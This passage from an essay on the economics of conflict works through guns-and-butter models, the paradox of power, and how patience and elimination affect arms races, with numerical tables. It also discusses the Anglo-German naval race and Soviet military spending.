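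This complicates the claim that a competitor with slack can invest, grow and later overtake its rivals. Suppose one of two countries with 100 each spends some safe years building workshops and returns with 200. Both countries now make 75 guns, so the investing country's chance of winning is still 50%. Each country's expected butter rises from 50 to 75, which means the rival gets half the gain from an investment it did not make. In Alexander's example, the Aztecs come back with twice the strength, but a country that doubles its resources may be no stronger on the battlefield.

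Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the model with 279 people in 24 experiments, reported in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998). The participants' choices were much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to the cooperative solution, which would have given the group the most income. Choices drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially between people who kept the same partner. The experiments also supported the paradox of power. They seem to show that people can arrive at roughly the equilibrium choices when the payoffs are explicit, but they don't show that governments face such payoffs.

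Durham and her co-authors use Vietnam as a historical example, though a small country's victory can have more than one explanation. In their model, the poorer side does well because it has as many guns as the richer side, or nearly as many. *Power, Capabilities, and Paradoxical Conflict Outcomes* (Maoz 1989) addresses a different puzzle, in which militarily superior states still lose. Under the ratio formula, a superior state can lose only through bad luck.

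### Where the paradox fails

Hirshleifer's exception is that the richer side gains ground when decisiveness, m, is high enough. The two countries still want equal numbers of guns, but they want so many that the poorer one runs out of resources first. At m = 10, the poorer country has to own more than 83% of what its rival owns to keep up. The next table compares the results at low and high decisiveness.

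| Resources | Decisiveness (m) | Guns | Richer side's chance | Expected butter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | 1 | 40 and 40 | 50% | 40 and 40 |
| 100 and 60 | 10 | 68 and 60 | 78% | 25 and 7 |
| 200 and 100 | 1 | 75 and 75 | 50% | 75 and 75 |
| 200 and 100 | 10 | 119 and 100 | 85% | 69 and 12 |

If two countries have resources of 100 and 60, the richer one improves its relative position only if m is above about 5. If they have 100 and 20, an m of about 3 is enough. The country that doubled its resources also does far better when decisiveness is high. Its expected butter rises from 9 to 69, while its rival's rises only from 9 to 12. So although high decisiveness makes a weak period dangerous, it also lets the investor keep most of the gain.

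Complementary goods are another exception. So far, one country's butter has been a perfect substitute for the other's. If the countries instead produce goods that are more useful together, such as grain and tools, the scarcer good becomes more valuable, so the poorer country gives up more when it moves workers into arms factories. Suppose the value of the pool is twice the square root of the product of the two countries' outputs. With resources of 100 and 60 and m = 1, the richer country now makes about 45 guns and the poorer about 32, and the richer country's chance of winning rises from 50% to 58%. The weak form of the paradox still holds, because the poorer country devotes a larger share of its budget to guns.

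In *Guns and Butter*, Choi (2020) studied complementary goods with a related utility function and concluded that how much a state arms depends mainly on how much it could produce from its own resources, a factor that hardly matters in the basic model. Peace is an unstable equilibrium in Choi's model. If either state acquires even a small arsenal, each responds to the other by arming more until both reach the armed equilibrium.

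Garfinkel and Skaperdas add risk aversion, the preference for a certain amount over a gamble with the same average. They state that if the countries are risk-averse, the one with more resources is more likely to win. This result requires a defeated country to keep some of its starting wealth, which the basic model does not allow. If the loser is left with nothing, a rich country and a poor one would be in the same position after losing, and two equally risk-averse countries still choose the same quantity of guns.

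Hirshleifer's paradox weakens as countries care more about survival and less about butter. In the first case, the richer country could make 90 guns against its neighbour's 40 and raise its chance of winning to 69%. It doesn't, because so little butter would be left that its expected share would fall from 40 to 21. A government that feared conquest more than poverty might accept that loss. If both countries cared only about winning and put everything into guns, the richer one would have a 62.5% chance of winning at m = 1 and would be almost certain to win at m = 10.

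### Why the less productive side arms more

If productivity differs, the condition for each country becomes βᵢGᵢ = m pⱼB, where j is the other country. A gun costs β units of butter, so guns are more expensive for the country that is better at making butter. Dividing one country's condition by the other's gives

G₂/G₁ = (β₁/β₂)^(1/(1 + m))

Suppose both countries have resources of 100, but country 1 makes four units of butter from each unit of resources and country 2 makes one. At m = 1, country 2 makes twice as many guns as country 1, about 83 against 42. Country 1 produces 233 of the 250 units of butter but has only a one-in-three chance of winning all 250, so it expects 83. Country 2 produces the other 17 and expects 167. If country 1 were no more productive than country 2, each would expect 50, so country 1's higher productivity helps both countries but helps country 2 much more.

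Doubling β lowers a country's own chance of winning, whereas doubling its resources, R, leaves the chances unchanged as long as both countries produce some butter. An investment that improves only a competitor's production can therefore make it less likely to win. Investing in cheaper or better guns would work differently, but the basic model leaves that out because it gives both sides the same military technology.

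Skaperdas illustrates the point with the invasions out of Central Asia, when tribal federations with low productivity overran richer settled states, from the Roman empires to India and China. The Arab historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on similar cycles, in which warriors conquer a productive region, grow civilised and soft, and fall to the next invaders. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe more broadly that for much of history, kings, lords and knights owed their standard of living to coercion rather than production.

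Skaperdas warns against taking the inverse relation between productivity and power literally. The more productive side is sometimes also the more powerful one, and with a more general production function the less productive country need not have the advantage. He still thinks that improving a country's productivity strongly tends to reduce its power. His illustrations can also be read differently. Steppe peoples lived on horseback, so they may have been unusually good at fighting for the resources they put into it, in which case the model's explanation of their victories would be wrong.

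He also reports work by Francisco Gonzalez (2003) on incentives to innovate over time. Under some conditions, a country that adopted a better technology would end up consuming less, so it would refuse the technology even if it were free. Gonzalez thinks this is relevant to many cases in which societies were slow to adopt better methods or rejected them. Even when the payoff from an investment arrives on time, it may leave a competitor without protection worse off if it mostly gives the neighbours something to take.

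### What one period leaves out

Skaperdas describes the basic analysis as static, with no feedback through time. Countries make guns and butter, settle who gets the butter, and consume it. They cannot save butter or turn it into workshops, so the country that returned with 200 had to acquire its extra resources outside the model. No choice makes a country weaker now and stronger later, so there is no delayed payoff for slack to protect. Patience makes no difference either, because countries receive every gain in the same period in which they use resources to get it.

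The model also leaves out elimination. The loser gets no butter, but there are no later rounds, so it cannot be shut out of them and the winner cannot benefit from having one fewer rival. This omission makes the poorer side in particular look stronger than it is. A country that spends 67% of its resources on guns may match a richer neighbour this year but have too little left to repair its roads. The country with 20 produces no butter, so it has nothing to live on if it loses, and the model cannot show whether it could arm again the following year.

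## Whether caring about the future calms a race or feeds it

When rivals meet more than once, each has to decide how much weight to give later rounds. Economists express this weight as a discount factor d between 0 and 1, so that 100 units of butter next round count as 100d now. A patient country has a d close to 1. The same number can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Game theorists call this weight the shadow of the future, and a familiar result is that giving later rounds more weight helps rivals cooperate.

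To see why, suppose Rome and China play the game in the payoff table on every turn, and each promises to build for as long as the other builds and to arm forever once the other has armed. Keeping the promise yields 3 per turn, while breaking it yields 4 once and then 1 per turn, so a player does better by keeping it whenever d is above one third. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, mentions a well-known example, Robert Axelrod's argument that opposing trench units in the First World War became more cooperative because they faced each other for so long.

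The promise works only if the victim survives to retaliate. If an armed Rome conquers China at once and collects 4 on every turn from then on, attacking beats building at any value of d, and the more Rome cares about the future, the more it gains by attacking. Much of the disagreement about patience comes from different assumptions about what happens to the loser.

### Peace that needs an army

*Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that, in each of an endless series of periods, divide their resources between guns and butter and decide whether to attack. Powell gives conditions under which an equilibrium where neither state ever attacks is guaranteed to exist. One pair of peaceful payoffs is better for both states than any other, and exactly one peaceful Markov perfect equilibrium produces it. In that equilibrium, the states respond only to their current situation and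 not to how they got there, so peace does not depend on either state punishing past offences.

James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) examines when states can keep the peace by arming enough to deter an attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend his model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. War in the model is a costly lottery. The loser drops out and gets nothing from then on, while the winner takes over the loser's territory and never needs arms again. Two states at peace can therefore cut their arms only to the point where one of them would do better by suddenly building up and attacking.

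A simplified version with invented numbers shows where that point lies. Two states each receive 100 units per turn and spend a of them on arms, so each consumes 100 − a per turn while peace lasts. Either can secretly raise its arms to b for one turn and then attack, winning with probability b/(a + b). A conqueror consumes 105 per turn afterwards, its own 100 plus a net gain of 5 from the conquered land.

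| Discount factor (d) | Lowest arms that keep the peace | Highest arms that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 23 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Above 0.95 | None | None |

If neither state has any arms and d is 0.9, peace is worth 1,000 and a surprise attack nearly 1,045. If each has 0.75 units of arms, the best surprise attack requires about 26 units and is worth no more than peace. The upper limit exists because arms are expensive, and at some point a state would rather gamble on a war that ends the spending than keep paying forever.

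More patience makes peace harder to keep in this example. The attacker goes without butter for only one turn, while the rewards of conquest continue indefinitely, so a higher d makes those rewards worth more to the attacker without changing the sacrifice. The result depends partly on the assumption that the rival can't see the build-up in time to respond.

Bressler and his co-authors also find that when defenders have a large advantage, states need few arms to deter each other and are better off than under any other conditions. As attack becomes easier, they have to spend more on deterrence for as long as peace lasts. The large map that let Rome and China build therefore still helps when the game has no end.

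### Winning today to be stronger tomorrow

Contrary to the usual conclusion, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* that competitors in their model of conflict over time waste more when they value the future more. Waste also increases with the potential growth rate of resources, competitors' initial resources and the effectiveness of conflict, which corresponds to decisiveness, m.

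Adding a second turn to the guns-and-butter model shows the mechanism. Two countries start with 100 units each, m is 1, and the winner of the first turn may also be in a better position on the second. Let A be how much more butter the winner can then expect than the loser. Each country now arms to win both the butter and this advantage, so its condition changes from G₁ = p₂B to

G₁ = p₂(B + dA)

In equilibrium, each makes 50 + dA/4 guns on the first turn. The table shows how this depends on what the loser has left.

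| Winner's and loser's resources on the second turn | Advantage from winning (A) | Guns each at d = 0.5 | Guns each at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 and 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 180 and 20 | 50 | 56 | 63 |
| 200 and 0 | 200 | 75 | 100 |

A three-to-one lead in resources gives no advantage here because of the paradox of power. Patience affects arming only when the loser is too weak to catch up. If defeat means elimination and d is 1, both countries put all their resources into guns on the first turn.

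The same example shows the effects of the other factors on Skaperdas and Syropoulos's list. If resources double between the turns and defeat means elimination, A rises to 400, and even countries with a d of 0.5 put everything into guns. Without growth, reducing m from 1 to 0.5 lowers their guns from 75 to 50. Doubling resources on both turns doubles the number of guns but leaves their share of the budget unchanged.

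However, the example supports only part of the 1996 result. When one country eliminates the other, the winner needs no guns on the second turn, so the extra guns made on the first turn replace those that two surviving rivals would have made later. Patience therefore brings the arms race forward, but over both turns the countries still lose half of what they could have had, whatever the value of d.

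### When fighting beats settling

Caring about the future can also make open war attractive, because victory saves the cost of future arms. In the one-turn model, where there is no future spending to save, two equal countries each got 50 units of butter by settling, against an expected 40 from a war that destroyed a fifth of the butter.

Now suppose they will meet again next turn with 100 units each, and a war today would eliminate the loser. If they settle, each expects 50 now and another 50 next turn, after buying new guns. If they fight, each expects 40 now and has an even chance of getting all 200 next turn, which is worth 100 on average. War is better for both whenever d is above 0.2. No division of today's butter can then prevent it, because the two countries together expect more from war than from peace.

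They could do better still by agreeing to make no guns on the second turn, but nobody can enforce that agreement. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, give two conditions for war. The first is that rivals can make short-term deals under the threat of force but can't make binding long-term deals about arms. The second is that war changes their future positions in a way that a settlement does not. McBride and Skaperdas credit a finite-period model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) with showing how open conflict can result. In such a model, war can break out even if neither side misjudges the other's strength.

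McBride and Skaperdas extend the reasoning to a contest without a fixed end. With fixed spending on arms, war pays if

output destroyed now < (d/(1 − d)) × both sides' arms spending per period

Suppose a war would destroy 20 units of output and the two sides together spend 4 units per period on arms. With a discount factor of d = 0.8, the present value of future arms spending is 16, so both sides prefer peace. At d = 0.9 it is 36, and war is the better choice.

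If the groups can choose how much to spend on arms, patience also makes them spend more. When war destroys half of one period's output, raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's spending. At m = 1 and d = 0.9, each side would spend more than twice the whole contested output in every period, which few real groups could afford. McBride and Skaperdas therefore suggest that a shortage of money may sometimes avert war. They add that some rebel groups raise money by selling rights to minerals they don't yet control.

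This complicates the idea that spare resources calm a race. Without money or credit, two patient rivals may be unable to arm enough to make war worthwhile. Money would give each of them more slack to absorb an attack, but it would also let each fund an attack on the other.

A longer version of their model gives a more reassuring result. The basic model assumes that one defeat is final, but in the longer version a group has to win several battles to eliminate its opponent, and each victory makes the next more likely. Armed peace then holds under a wider range of conditions, because total victory takes longer. Peace is never guaranteed, since total victory remains the only way to stop paying for arms.

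### Saving next to a possible enemy

The countries in these examples can't save. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, let them choose between arming and investing for the future. Two countries live through two periods. The first is always peaceful, and each country divides its income, Y, between consumption, guns, G, and saving, Z. In the second period there is a conflict with a known probability q. If it happens, both countries' savings go into a common pool, which they divide according to their guns. Otherwise each keeps its own savings, and its guns turn out to be useless. Country 1 maximises

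U₁ = ln(Y₁ − G₁ − Z₁) + d[q ln(p₁(Z₁ + Z₂)) + (1 − q) ln Z₁]

where p₁ is its share of the pool under the ratio formula. The logarithms mean that an extra unit is worth more to a country that has little. The next table solves the model for incomes of 100 and 25, with m and d equal to 1.

| Chance of conflict (q) | Country | Consumes | Saves | Spends on guns | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
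| 50% | Larger | 48% | 44% | 8% | 66% |
| 50% | Smaller | 53% | 30% | 17% | 34% |
| 90% | Larger | 44% | 42% | 14% | 63% |
| 90% | Smaller | 58% | 8% | 33% | 37% |

The smaller country saves a lower share of its income and spends a higher share on guns. It needs its own savings less because it can take some of its neighbour's in a conflict. At q = 50%, it puts 7.5 units into the pool and takes out 17.8. Garfinkel and her co-authors call the larger country's behaviour prudence and the smaller country's predation. The larger country still has more guns, 8.2 against 4.3, and nearly six times the savings. As the table shows, a greater risk of conflict shifts power towards the smaller country.

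Here patience increases productive investment, but it also increases arming. If d rises from 0.5 to 1 at q = 50%, the larger country's savings grow from 30 to 44 units and its guns from 5.5 to 8.2. The smaller country's savings grow from 4.9 to 7.5 and its guns from 2.8 to 4.3. The balance of power moves only slightly, towards the smaller country.

A neighbour's growth can help or hurt the larger country, depending on their relative size. A very small neighbour spends much of any extra income on guns, so its growth makes the larger country worse off. Once the two are closer in size, more of the extra income goes into savings, and the larger country can expect to gain from the bigger pool.

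### Refusing trade and better technology

Garfinkel and colleagues use this result to explain why a country might refuse to trade. In the main version of their model, each country makes one of the two inputs for final goods, and output is higher when both are available. Trade raises both countries' incomes, but the smaller country gains more in proportion because it gets access to so much of the input it lacked. It then spends part of that gain on guns.

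Whether the larger country agrees to trade depends on how much larger it is. In an illustrative case, the chance of conflict is 90% and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 4. If the larger country has four times its neighbour's resources, trade raises its income by 11% and its neighbour's by 56%. Its share of the pool in a conflict falls from 63% to 59%, but it still prefers to trade. If it has 19 times the resources, trade raises its income by only 3.5% and more than doubles its neighbour's. The larger country's share falls from 80% to 73%, and it is better off refusing.

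The larger country is more willing to trade when conflict is less likely or the two inputs are harder to substitute for each other. As the rest of the world grows, an embargo on a rival becomes less attractive because the rival can trade elsewhere, but a blockade that cuts the rival off from everyone becomes more attractive.

Garfinkel and her co-authors compare the model with American policy towards Japan before the Pacific war. Between 1937 and 1940, Japan imported 90% of the petroleum it used, two thirds of it from the United States. Between 1939 and 1941, the United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half and doubled its military spending. Britain, by contrast, kept trading with Germany until war broke out in 1914. Garfinkel and her co-authors don't claim that the model fully explains these decisions. The probability of conflict is fixed in the model, so an embargo can't provoke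 a war, which is an important omission in the Japanese case.

Garfinkel and her co-authors report a related finding, published by Gonzalez in 2005, that people might adopt inefficient technologies to discourage future aggression by rivals. Suppose an attack costs a rival 40 units and gives it an even chance of taking everything a country makes. With an old technology, the country makes 70 units. The rival can expect to take only 35, so it doesn't attack. A new technology would raise output to 100 and the rival's expected take to 50, so the rival would attack. The country could then expect to keep only 50 units, so it is better off keeping the old technology and its 70 units.

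### An experiment on the dark side of the future

Researchers have struggled to test these ideas with historical data because they can seldom measure how much a government cares about the future. Tingley therefore tested Fearon's (1995) model of preventive war in a laboratory. In this model, a state that expects its rival to become stronger may attack while it still has the advantage.

Two anonymous participants, A and B, divided a resource worth one point, or one dollar, in every period. A proposed a division, and B accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, each lost 0.2 points, and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for that period and all later ones. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% from the second period on, and both players knew it would rise. After each period, the game had a 30% chance of continuing in one version and a 70% chance in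 the other. Each version had 36 participants.

In the long version, the game lasts 3.33 periods on average. If B fights in the first period, it can expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2, or about 2.13 points. If B waits, A will offer only 0.24 per period once A is strong. Even if A gives up the entire resource in the first period, B can expect only 1 + 0.56, or 1.56 points, so B should reject every offer. In the short version, fighting is worth only 0.8 points, and B should accept any first offer of at least about 0.73.

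A would promise B a better share later, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it becomes strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Participants played the game against each of 11 opponents and then repeated the series. This table gives the share of first-period offers they rejected.

| First-period offers | Series | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
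|---|---|---|---|
| All offers | First | 54% | 55% |
| All offers | Second | 63% | 51% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 43% | 24% |
| 0.7 or more | Second | 61% | 35% |

Across all offers, the longer shadow of the future made no real difference to rejections in the first series. In the second, it raised them by 12 percentage points, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The effect is much clearer for generous offers, where the predictions differ most, and for these offers it appears in both series.

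Behaviour still fell well short of the theory's prediction that B rejects every offer in the long version and accepts offers of 0.73 or more in the short one. In the short version, with a 30% chance of continuing, offers averaged 0.56 in the first series and 0.63 in the second, so many rejections may have been sensible responses to low offers.

Tingley thinks the participants were learning. He also ran the long version with a game theory class, partly before and partly after a lecture on repeated games. Students who had heard the lecture made higher first offers and were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject one, but the uncertainty range for rejections ran from a 5-point decrease to a 25-point increase. The main experiment is better evidence that people can respond to these incentives, at least when someone explains the rules and the exact probabilities, both of which governments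 have to guess.

### Patience without slack

A in Tingley's game is like an investor waiting for a delayed payoff. It is weak now, but everyone knows it will soon be strong, and it could give up everything in the first period in exchange for safety. Its patience does not protect it, because B is patient too. An impatient B would take the generous offer and not worry about A's later strength. The more B cares about the future, the more reason it has to attack before A becomes strong.

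What A lacks is slack. It would be safe if B could not reach it during the first period, however patient B was.

Caring more about the future can be a reason to race harder when losing a round means elimination. In the two-turn example with elimination, countries that ignored the future spent half their resources on guns, and countries that valued it fully spent all of them. If the losers had kept their 100 units for the next turn, both kinds of country would have spent half. Persuading rivals to think further ahead may therefore do little to slow a race, or may speed it up, unless something also ensures that the loser of one round can take part in the next.

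## Two arms races and the rivals' ability to pay

A rich country can lose an arms race for lack of money, because its government can spend only what it can tax or borrow and may need that money for something more urgent. The two standard examples are Germany, which challenged the British navy before the First World War and fell behind, and the Soviet Union, which kept up with the United States for decades and then collapsed. Money mattered in both races, but its role was more complicated than people often suppose.

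### The German fleet as a delayed payoff

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began an investment that would take many years to produce benefits. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, wanted a battle fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. According to Dirk Bönker's encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Tirpitz reasoned that such a fleet would deter Britain and force it to treat Germany as an equal. A half-built fleet could do neither, and it gave Britain a reason to attack before it was finished. German leaders feared a repeat of 1807, when the Royal Navy attacked Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet.

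Britain built more ships instead of attacking, a response that the ten-turn example left out. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, and both navies began to measure their strength in ships of the new type. A German law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years.

The next table uses figures from Hurd and Castle's *German Sea-Power* (1914). It shows how many dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured, each country laid down. The spending figures for the last three years are estimates, not final accounts.

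| Financial year | British ships | German ships | German naval spending | Share met from loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | £11.3m | 20% |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | £12.0m | 21% |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | £14.2m | 20% |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | £16.5m | 26% |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | £20.1m | 27% |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | £20.8m | 26% |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | £22.0m | 24% |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | £22.6m | 18% |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | £22.9m | 11% |

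In the first four years, Britain laid down 12 ships and Germany 9, which put Germany above its two-thirds target for the new type. Britain's Liberal government wanted money for social reform and had been economising on the navy. *Financing the Royal Navy, 1905-1914* argues that the economising was a mistake because it encouraged German ambitions. In this account, ministers did not realise how much they could raise from income tax and death duties.

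In 1909 many people in Britain suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its warship building, and the British government ordered eight warships in a single year. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, proposed to pay for them and for social reform with the "People's Budget", which raised taxes on large incomes, inheritances and land. The House of Lords rejected it in November 1909. The government held an election, and the Lords accepted the budget in April 1910. According to *Financing the Royal Navy, 1905-1914*, the new tax system provided the revenue the government needed until the First World War.

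Britain's slack in this race was largely its unused capacity to tax. Britain could let Germany come close, see what Germany was building and then order eight ships at once. But people in Berlin could easily mistake a small building programme for a lack of money or will. Slack that a rival can't see may protect its owner without discouraging the rival from starting a race.

Britain's naval budget grew greatly, but the cost was modest for the country as a whole. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) reports that British naval estimates, the sums planned for each year, rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914. Total defence spending rose from 2.2% of national output in 1898 to 3.2% in 1913.

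### Why Germany fell behind

Germany's economy was not much smaller than Britain's. It was behind for most of the period but briefly caught up in 1912 and 1913, according to the historical data that Garfinkel and colleagues cite. In the guns-and-butter model, two countries with economies of similar size would make similar numbers of guns. Yet by 1914 Britain was spending more than twice as much on its navy as Germany.

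One explanation is that the German government could not get at the country's wealth. The federal states kept most direct taxes, so the central government depended heavily on loans, customs duties and consumption taxes. Its debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. In 1909 Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow proposed a finance reform that included extending the inheritance tax to spouses and children. Conservatives, many of them landowners, joined the Catholic Centre Party to defeat the extension. The Reichstag, the national parliament, raised other taxes instead, mainly on consumption and financial transactions, and Bülow resigned.

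The reform brought in revenue even though the inheritance tax did not pass. In Hurd and Castle's figures, the part of naval spending that Germany did not borrow rose from £14.7 million in 1909–10 to £20.4 million in 1913–14, an increase of 38%. Borrowing for the navy fell by more than half over the same period. A government that was running out of money would probably have borrowed more or cut total naval spending, and Germany did neither. Hurd and Castle thought that German spending on armaments had outrun the state's financial resources without seriously harming the economy, and that Germany would soon be able to bear much heavier burdens.

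The other explanation is that Germany put its army first. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and enlarging its forces, and Germany also had to prepare for war with Russia's ally France. German politicians could agree to tax property when the money was for the army. In 1913 the Reichstag approved more than 100,000 additional soldiers and a one-off wealth tax to help pay for them. The tax was expected to raise about a billion marks, or £49 million, which was more than the entire naval budget for two years.

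These explanations are compatible, but the 1913 tax makes it hard to accept the first alone. Political resistance limited what Germany could raise, and the army had the stronger claim on that money. The 1908 law had set the rate of four ships a year for only four years, so the slower shipbuilding after 1911–12 is weaker evidence of surrender than it seems. 1914-1918-online reports that German naval leaders struggled until 1914 to admit they had lost.

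Britain did not have to make the same choice. The sea protected it from invasion by land, and its regular army had 181,100 soldiers in 1913, slightly fewer than in 1898. According to Skold, the army's budget hardly grew between 1904 and 1914. Agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 also left Britain with one main naval rival instead of three. Germany could be invaded by two powerful neighbours in any year, so it needed to defend its borders more urgently than it needed a fleet that might become useful in the 1920s.

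*Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, a set of extracts from the historian's 1994 article, applies similar reasoning to the outbreak of war. Ferguson argues that Germany had the wealth to defend itself better, but that Prussian Conservatives and defenders of the federal states' rights capped central revenue. Germany's generals therefore expected to fall behind on land. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that any further wait would reduce their chances. Moltke was in the position of player B in Tingley's experiment, who can fight now or face a stronger opponent next period.

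Ferguson concludes that higher German military spending could have made war less likely in 1914. This is possible, but it assumes that France and Russia would not have responded with still larger armies. If they had, German generals might still have concluded, a year or two later, that their chance of winning was shrinking.

### What Britain won

In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany was only four ships short of the 30 it needed for the two-thirds ratio Tirpitz had wanted, but coming so close gained it little political influence. 1914-1918-online describes the race as decided almost as soon as it began, because Britain had shown that it would pay whatever was necessary to stay ahead.

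Britain spent heavily on its navy, but its lead over Germany still shrank. In Skold's figures, it had 6.3 large warships for every German one in 1902 but only 1.75 in 1913, though ships became obsolete so quickly that it is hard to say which to count. He calls the naval expansion a deadweight loss for the empire's finances. It resembles a race to the bottom because both countries spent money they could have used elsewhere, although Britain would have been in a worse position if it alone had stopped building.

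The race with Germany may not account for all of the increase in British naval spending. Until after 1906, British naval planners worried mainly about France and Russia, and many historians of the Royal Navy now think that earlier accounts exaggerated Germany's influence on British policy. Skold replies in effect that the ships countered Germany whatever ministers' reasons for ordering them. That argument is reasonable for measuring the balance of power, but less so for deciding what caused the spending.

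### Counting Soviet guns

In the Cold War the smaller rival, the Soviet Union, kept up for much longer. A Cato Institute study identifies three rapid American military build-ups after 1948: in 1950–53, in 1965–68, and from 1978 into the late 1980s. Large cuts followed the first two. The Soviet build-up was steadier. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet economy was roughly half the size of the American economy. At that size, the Soviet Union needed to spend 12% of its output to match the United States spending 6%. If its economy was really only a third as large, it needed to spend 18%.

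Nobody knows exactly how much it spent. The main estimates range from about 2% to 25% of output, even though some of them cover nearly the same forces.

| Estimate | Military share of output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget, 1980s | About 2% | Mostly pay and upkeep, with little of the cost of weapons |
| CIA, before 1976 | 6–8% | Forces counted from outside, with low estimates of ruble costs |
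| CIA, from 1976 | 11–13% | Similar forces, with higher estimates of ruble costs |
| CIA, mid-1980s | 15–17% | Later forces and newer prices |
| Soviet government, 1989 | About 8% | A fuller budget, still at official prices |
| Some outside economists | 20–25% or more | More hidden spending or a smaller economy |

The CIA could not rely on Soviet accounts, so it counted what Soviet military spending had bought. Analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to estimate the number of missiles, tanks, ships and soldiers. They worked out what each would cost, added estimates for research and upkeep, and converted dollar costs into rubles where they had no Soviet prices.

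In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defense, mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles than analysts had assumed. The forces were much the same as before, but Soviet arms factories were less efficient than analysts had thought. The new estimate therefore implied that the Soviet Union was poorer than previously believed, rather than more dangerous, which is easy to miss when people quote only the percentage.

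Dollar estimates have a different bias. The Soviet Union paid its conscripts very little, so valuing their service at American wages makes its huge army look very expensive. The estimated military burden also depends on the size of the whole economy. If a country spends 150 units on its military and is thought to produce 1,000, its burden appears to be 15%, but if it actually produces only 700, the burden is about 21%.

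### Whether the United States outspent the Soviet Union into collapse

The argument for this claim begins with the difference in size between the two economies. A country that spends 15% of its output on its military has less left for consumers and new machinery than a rival that spends 6%. The burden became harder to bear as Soviet growth slowed in the 1970s. The United States then enlarged its forces and in 1983 announced a missile defence research programme, which threatened to start a new and expensive kind of competition. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, complained about the cost of the military and sought agreements to reduce it.

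The timing fits less well. American military spending rose from a little under 5% of output in the late 1970s to about 6% in the mid-1980s. If this increase had forced the Soviet Union into a ruinous response, Soviet spending should have accelerated. But in 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet spending had slowed from 4–5% a year to about 2% after 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown. Gorbachev announced large troop cuts in December 1988, three years before the state dissolved, so the military burden was falling when the crisis became acute.

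A heavy military burden doesn't by itself destroy a state. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union devoted more than half its output to the war and survived. But its people were fighting an invasion, and they probably tolerated sacrifices that they would not have accepted through forty years of peace.

Some accounts attribute the slowdown to the Soviet economic system rather than to American pressure. Soviet planners could build more steelworks and tractor factories, but they were poor at finding out what people wanted, closing wasteful plants or rewarding better methods. The country already invested around 30% of its output, with falling returns. It is therefore unclear that money saved on tanks would have produced much growth, since a competitor with slack may still lack good investments.

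Falling oil prices made the problem urgent. The average world price fell from about $28 a barrel in 1985 to about $14 in 1986, and oil and gas exports earned most of the foreign currency the Soviet Union used to buy grain and machinery. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms after 1991, made this loss central to his account of the Soviet collapse. But many other oil exporters also lost revenue in 1986 and did not collapse.

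The explanation must therefore include political choices. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cut an important source of tax revenue. His reforms weakened the planners' control over factories before markets could replace it. He also allowed contested elections and declined to use force to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power. In 1991 the Soviet republics withheld much of the revenue the central government depended on, and in December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union at an end. A more repressive leadership might have kept a poor and heavily armed state together for longer.

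The arms race probably reduced the Soviet Union's slack. With 15% of output going to the military, the government had less room to absorb bad harvests, low oil prices or mistaken reforms. That makes the military burden one cause of the collapse, but it does not show that the American build-up of the 1980s caused it.

### What two famous races can establish

The British and American victories illustrate a mechanism but do not show how often it operates. People remember them partly because one side clearly lost. A fair sample would also include races that ended quietly, exhausted both sides or went to the poorer side. In both cases the richer competitor also had other advantages, including better access to the sea and wealthier allies, so the effect of money is hard to isolate.

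The cases are more useful as counterexamples to sweeping claims. Germany had nearly the same output as its rival but could raise less money for ships, so total wealth is a poor measure of ability to pay. The Soviet Union was poorer than its rival but carried a much heavier burden for decades, as the paradox of power would suggest. Still, a burden that a country can bear for a year may be much harder to bear after forty.

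Researchers who study arms races statistically have mostly asked whether the races end in war, rather than who wins them. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came with an arms race, but only 3 of the 71 without one. Paul Diehl later counted arms races differently and found that only about a quarter of the disputes preceded by a mutual build-up led to war. The results differed partly because Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries. Even a perfect count would not show whether arming caused the wars or countries armed because they expected them.

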